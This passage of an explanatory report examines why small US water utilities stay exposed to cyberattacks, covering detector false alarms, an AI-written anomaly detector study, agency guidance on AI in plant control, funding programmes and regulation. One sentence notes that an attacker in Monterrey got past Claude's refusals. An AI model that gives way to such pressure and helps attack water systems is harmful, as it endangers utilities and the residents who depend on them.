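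These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance. Each one comes from whichever detector in its group did best on that alteration, but a plant would have to choose a detector in advance. One statistical detector, which looks for changes from one reading to the next, could not detect a constant false offset. Blakely also drew the test period from the detectors' training data, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to avoid detection.

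The real plant ran steadily for almost the whole record. Blakely expects that learned models might do better on a process that often starts, stops or changes mode. A pump station that switches on and off all day may be more like this, so the results don't show which detector a water utility should buy.

### What false alarms cost a small crew

A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. Blakely calculates that a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1 per cent about 29.

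If an operator needs 20 minutes to investigate each alarm, three take an hour and 29 take almost ten hours, more than a full shift. Checking in person takes longer. Staff at Wright and Lampe's fictional utility travel one to two hours to reach remote stations.

Real attacks are also rare. Even at three false alarms a day, a utility attacked once in five years would see about 5,500 false alarms and one real one. A crew that has checked thousands of false alarms may well ignore the real one.

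The utility could sound the alarm only after ten suspicious readings in a row, which would take five minutes. Water rising at 0.4 metres an hour would gain only about 3 centimetres in that time. Waiting would prevent fewer false alarms if false readings come in clusters, and it would be too slow for a process that can become dangerous in seconds.

### What AI adds to plant defence, and what it risks

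AI can reduce the work of building a physics-based detector. In *PIA*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a description of a water network and a year of normal readings, and asked it to write checks, such as whether a tank's level responds to its pumps as it should. The model could test each check against the normal data but never saw an attack. Sessions took just over three minutes on average.

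In the final test, the resulting detectors flagged 87 per cent of the time spent under attack, compared with 35 per cent for the best of six existing detectors. About one flagged hour in nine was a false alarm, roughly the same as for the best existing detector. The model did much worse when it couldn't test its checks on data, so general knowledge of pumps and tanks wasn't enough.

The test covered seven attacks in a standard benchmark. The detectors mostly missed one, in which the reported tank level stayed normal. Blakely's results are a good reason to expect a lower score at a working utility.

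AI might also help check controller programs. SIGNAL Media's *Researchers Apply AI To Defend Against Stuxnet-Like Cyber Attacks* describes how Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology used AI to translate controllers' specifications into formal rules. At the tank, one rule might be that the pump must never run when the level is above 5.7 metres. Industry would still have to turn the research into something plants can use.

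The joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They can invent plausible but false information, and their reasoning is hard to audit. The agencies also advise against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Predictive models can also become less accurate when the plant changes, for instance after the town installs a larger pump. False alarms distract operators and may lead them to stop equipment unnecessarily. Staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they would need if it failed, so the guidance recommends training them to check its output against other sensors and their own senses. It also recommends that AI-enabled processes be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control.

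An AI system can also give attackers a way in, particularly if its supplier needs a permanent connection to the plant. The agencies prefer to send data out to the AI rather than give it lasting access to the control network. The Opus-written detectors suit this arrangement because they are fixed formulas that run without the model. If the town ran one on the office side of a data diode, an attacker who took it over could suppress its warnings but could not use it to reach the pump.

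## Why do many utilities remain exposed, and who is paying to change that?

Small water utilities remain exposed largely because security costs them far more per customer than it costs large utilities, and US law doesn't require them to pay for it. Customers pay for most of the existing protection. Since the July 2026 attacks, volunteers, security companies and AI developers have offered free help, but most of the federal money has only been proposed.

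### The cost of being small

The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, counts nearly 49,500 community water systems, meaning those that serve the same residents all year. About 81 per cent of them, or roughly 40,000 systems, serve 3,300 people or fewer. These small systems supply only 7 per cent of customers, an average of roughly 570 people each.

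Much of the cost of security doesn't shrink with the size of the town. Suppose a specialist costs $120,000 a year, an assumed figure:

| Who employs the specialist | People served | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| One average small system | 570 | $211 |
| Forty such systems together | 22,800 | $5.26 |
| One large city | 500,000 | $0.24 |

Few small systems could justify the first arrangement. According to Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026), many have only a handful of employees, and most utilities belong to local governments or special districts, where water spending competes with schools, roads and police. Hinchman's GAO testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), adds that the legal requirement to supply clean water can crowd out security spending.

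Some of the most useful measures cost almost nothing, such as changing a default password, but somebody has to know that the controller has one. Hinchman reports that CISA's regional staff still found such basic steps a significant challenge for water systems. A town also can't easily judge an integrator's work, so if two integrators bid and only one includes a gateway, the town will probably choose the cheaper bid without it.

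### Who bears the loss

Suppose an attack would cost a town's utility $50,000 in overtime and new equipment, and cost residents and businesses $200,000 while they boil water or close. A gateway costs $4,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. It saves the utility an average of $2,000 a year (4 per cent of $50,000), which is less than the gateway's price. But it also saves residents and businesses an average of $8,000 a year, so the town as a whole saves $10,000, more than twice the price.

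A council that owns its utility could count both savings, but only the $4,000 appears in its budget. Some of the benefit goes to people outside the town, because hospitals and power stations depend on water. Foreign attackers may care more about causing national alarm than about harming the town. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, wrote after the July attacks, "The threat is geopolitical, while the defense is municipal" (quoted by ASIS International).

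Losses vary widely. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) reports that attacks have forced dozens of water utilities to take systems offline, work manually or suspend billing and customer services. KSL's *Is our water safe?* (2026), which summarises the Pew analysis, gives an estimated cost of $18 million for a 2019 ransomware attack on Baltimore's city systems. That attack stopped water bills for months, and the figure includes lost or delayed penalty revenue, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a compromised pump controller.

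A Utah state audit, also cited by KSL, describes a case closer to a small utility's situation. A 2023 attack on one city's water system forced staff to work manually for about three weeks. Water delivery continued, but recovery took 18 months and cost about $360,000. Pew found that utilities often pass such costs on to their customers.

### Mandatory rules for the grid, mostly voluntary ones for water

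Since 2005, US law has provided for mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power grid, meaning large power stations and high-voltage transmission. NERC writes the standards, including the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) rules on cybersecurity, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Regional bodies audit the most important grid operators at least every three years. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019, NERC announced a $10 million settlement over 127 violations by an unnamed company that the press identified as Duke Energy.

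It is hard to tell how many attacks these rules have prevented. No publicly known cyberattack has blacked out American customers, but that would also be true if nobody had seriously tried. The rules have at least given owners a reason to spend money before an attack, but they leave out most local distribution lines and place only light requirements on smaller sites.

Water utilities face much weaker requirements. Systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to computer systems, and prepare an emergency plan. They certify their own compliance to the EPA every five years. All of this is voluntary for smaller systems.

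In 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of the law. That year, its inspector general examined 1,062 larger systems, each serving at least 50,000 people, and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, which together served about 26.6 million people.

In March 2023, the EPA tried to go further without a new law. It told states to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during the on-site inspections they already make of water systems every three years. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had skipped the required rule-making procedure and exceeded its powers. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

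Hinchman reports that the EPA reviewed its powers at GAO's request and found that wastewater systems and small drinking water systems are not required to do risk assessments. The agency also found significant limits on its authority to fill that gap, which would probably take an act of Congress to close.

### Rules in Europe, Britain and Japan

The European Union's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors including energy, drinking water and wastewater to manage cyber risks. They must send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The most important organisations face fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, but most were late, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them. Germany's law took effect that December.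 Many village water suppliers are too small for the directive to cover.

Britain's 2018 regulations also apply only to operators above a certain size, which for drinking water suppliers is 200,000 people served. The small generator that stopped in July 2026 was below the reporting threshold for electricity. In November 2025, the government introduced a bill to cover companies that manage other organisations' IT and to let regulators designate critical suppliers. The bill could reach some of the contractors that small utilities depend on.

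Japan has traditionally relied on guidelines, and it issued new ones in August 2026, but it has also added legal duties. A law passed in May 2025 requires operators of designated critical infrastructure to report intrusions and lets the authorities disable servers used in serious attacks. The government is phasing the law in until 2027.

### Federal money since July

Before the attacks, Congress had authorised much of the federal support for water security without specifying funding for it. The Congressional Research Service found this gap in two programmes, one to give technical help to community water systems and one to pay for advanced technology.

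Congress has funded resilience grants for larger water systems since 2023. In August 2025, the EPA announced just over $9 million to help midsize and large systems with both cybersecurity and extreme weather. Systems must serve at least 10,000 people to qualify. Fewer than 5,000 community systems do, so an equal split would give each about $1,800.

The EPA also offers free security assessments, but other federal help may shrink. Hinchman reports that the 2027 budget request would cut infrastructure assessments and related work by about 42 per cent from their 2026 level, and CISA's work with infrastructure owners and other agencies by about 65 per cent. The administration made the request before the July attacks, and Congress makes the final decision.

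Lawmakers proposed new funding within weeks of the attacks, according to *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (Teale, 2026). KSL reports that one Senate proposal would provide $35 billion for water infrastructure as a whole, including cybersecurity. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) backs a Senate water bill that would renew the resilience grants and help utilities join WaterISAC. Only about 1 per cent of community water systems belong to WaterISAC, because small operators can't afford the fees, according to *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

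### Free help from states, volunteers and companies

The White House launched Project Watershed 250 in Texas on 31 August. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that it had been in development for months before the July attacks. The six-month pilot offers utilities assessments and hands-on repairs at no cost, with help from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Dragos and others, according to GovTech's *Texas Cyber Command Joins Federal Water Sector Cybersecurity Pilot*. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* reports more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants in the state, but gives no target for participation.

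The six-month pilot was still adding suppliers in November, almost halfway through, when Sovada (2026) announced in *Claroty Public Sector, LLC Services Available Through Project Watershed 250* that her company was in the first group of partners. The pilot is due to end around the end of February 2027, so it is too early to judge its results.

The Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association and the hacker group DEF CON Franklin launched in August, pays security firms to give rural utilities free intrusion detection and advice. By 20 November it had expanded to help utilities in 26 states, according to *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026). It grew out of a two-year project in which nearly 450 volunteers worked with utilities in seven states. Outside monitoring suits a town with one operator, who can't investigate several false alarms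 a day. The number of states doesn't show how many utilities the centre protects or whether it has stopped an attack.

Private companies have other offers:

| Programme | What it gives | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Dragos' Community Defense Program | Free monitoring software and training | US and Canadian utilities with annual revenue under $100 million |
| OpenAI's Daybreak for America | Access to its AI models | Local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks |
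| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | AI models, on-site engineers and threat research | Defenders who protect operational technology |
| Anthropic's programme for governments | Up to $15 million in AI credits in total | State, local, tribal and territorial governments |

Dragos' *Community Defense Program* predates the attacks. By October 2026, Dragos, the consultancy Accenture and SANS Institute had also set up a foundation to strengthen the cyber defences of US utilities. Sabin lists it among several initiatives meant to lower costs for infrastructure operators.

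Anthropic's $15 million program offers smaller governments up to $100,000 each in credits and may have extra places for large local bodies, including water and power districts, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. At $100,000 each, the money would cover 150 recipients, but there are 49,500 community water systems. California and Texas are among the first participants, according to SC World's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. A state could use its share on behalf of many towns, which would reach more places than 150 separate awards.

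Companies that offer utilities free monitoring software also benefit, because a utility that builds its defences around one supplier's software may have to start paying when the free period ends or lose its monitoring.

### How AI companies limit misuse and help defenders

AI companies monitor use, ban accounts and train models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals alone are not enough, since the Monterrey attacker got past Claude's objections.

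A company can also restrict its strongest model to selected users at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The scheme began with around 50 organisations and then added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure*.

Early access to an AI model gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable one. For operational technology, that time may be too short. Suppose defenders have a six-month lead and the vendor takes two months to write a patch. An office can install it in the remaining four months. If plants shut down once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year, only about a third will have a shutdown in those four months to install the patch.

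When Anthropic launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes a description of infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". The exposed modem at the hilltop tank is a good example, since the town needs somebody to reconfigure it rather than a model to find a new flaw.

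On-site engineers and training may therefore help small utilities more than access to a model. *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center to train state and local government defenders on its models, and that it is building the models into more than 35 companies' tools and services. These integrations could let a town benefit through its existing security supplier without learning to use the model itself.

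Restrictions can also slow defenders down, because their requests can look like an intruder's. Checking customers' identities helps a company tell the two apart, but the smallest utilities are the least likely to apply for special access. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to help local utilities get AI security tools and to set up a central channel between infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies, S&P Global reports. CISA would lead such coordination, but the government had spent the previous year cutting the agency's resources, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

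### Should the law require more?

NAWC (2026), which represents private water companies, blames the lack of uniform standards for leaving too many systems vulnerable. It says more than 90 per cent of its members have comprehensive security plans, while many other utilities lack basic protections. These are the association's own figures, and its members may be larger than the average utility. Even so, after two decades of a voluntary approach, attackers still found controllers that anybody could reach.

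Much of the water industry wants a Water Risk and Resilience Organization, an independent body that would write minimum requirements under EPA oversight, much as NERC does for the grid. A rival bill, the Water Cyber Shield Act, would have the EPA write the standards itself. The industry warns that EPA rules would treat very different systems alike. An industry-led body would probably know the equipment better, but utilities would have more influence over their own rules.

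The Congressional Research Service raises three difficulties with mandatory standards. Systems that already struggle with the existing requirements might fail stricter ones. EPA and state inspectors may understand water systems but lack cybersecurity expertise. Collecting information about every utility's weaknesses in one place would create a tempting target for attackers.

It also notes that water systems, unlike the grid, are mostly separate, so an attack on one stays local. This weakens the case for copying NERC. But a shared integrator can expose several separate systems to the same attack, as the similar set-ups among July's victims suggest.

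The industry's proposal would mainly cover utilities that serve at least 3,300 people. It would include about 9,400 community systems, which supply 93 per cent of customers, and leave out about 40,000 others. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect as many people as possible. But it would exempt towns like Braham, which has about 1,700 residents, and leave attackers plenty of easy targets for a campaign meant to frighten the country.

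After the July attacks, a coalition of security companies called for a binding federal directive on operational technology, ASIS International reported. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so a CISA directive would not require a town to do anything.

### Grants or shared staff?

Easterly wants Congress to put at least $3 billion over several years into cybersecurity grants for state and local governments, partly to replace old water controls and strengthen manual operation. If the full $3 billion were split evenly among community water systems, each would get about $60,000. That would pay for a gateway and some mechanical safeguards, but not a permanent specialist.

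Supporters of grants argue that a town shouldn't have to pay to defend itself against a foreign state. The main drawback of grants is that they pay for equipment once, but somebody has to maintain it every year.

Shared staff handle this problem better. The US Department of Agriculture already pays "circuit riders" to travel between rural utilities and help with operations. In 2025 it completed a year-long trial of cybersecurity support, with 24 full assessments and nearly 300 direct contacts. FDD reports that utilities were most willing to engage when the help was in person and in plain language. Bills to create dedicated cyber teams have bipartisan support, and Tisdale (2026) recommended such a scheme to a House subcommittee in May, along with EPA funding for AI tools for small utilities.

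The trial was small and didn't measure whether attacks became less likely. Even so, a town of 570 people seems better off paying first for a visit from someone who can find a forgotten modem than for another device. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky similarly argue for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026).

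### Should vendors pay?

Easterly also wants manufacturers to build in secure settings, modern authentication and safe remote access. A manufacturer can fix a problem once for every customer. Suppose a company spends $100,000 redesigning a controller so that it won't run until the installer sets a new password, and sells 10,000 of them. The change costs $10 per controller. If each owner instead paid an integrator $150 to do the same job later, the owners would pay $1.5 million in total.

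Supporters of legal liability argue that manufacturers won't make such changes unless insecurity costs them money. In 2023, the Biden administration proposed holding software makers liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, but Congress did not enact the proposal. Sales contracts also commonly limit what a buyer can recover.

Liability would be hard to apply to attacks like those in July. If a manufacturer's manual told installers to set a password and keep the controller off the internet, the manufacturer could blame the integrator, and the integrator could blame the town for refusing to pay for a gateway. A small integrator might go bankrupt before it could compensate 20 towns. The town would also need logs to prove what had happened, and few small utilities keep them.

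The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require most products with digital elements to have secure default settings. Manufacturers will also have to fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. The main requirements apply from December 2027. The act should improve the controllers that utilities buy after that date, but it provides no money to replace existing ones. Many controllers also stay in use a decade longer than a five-year support period.
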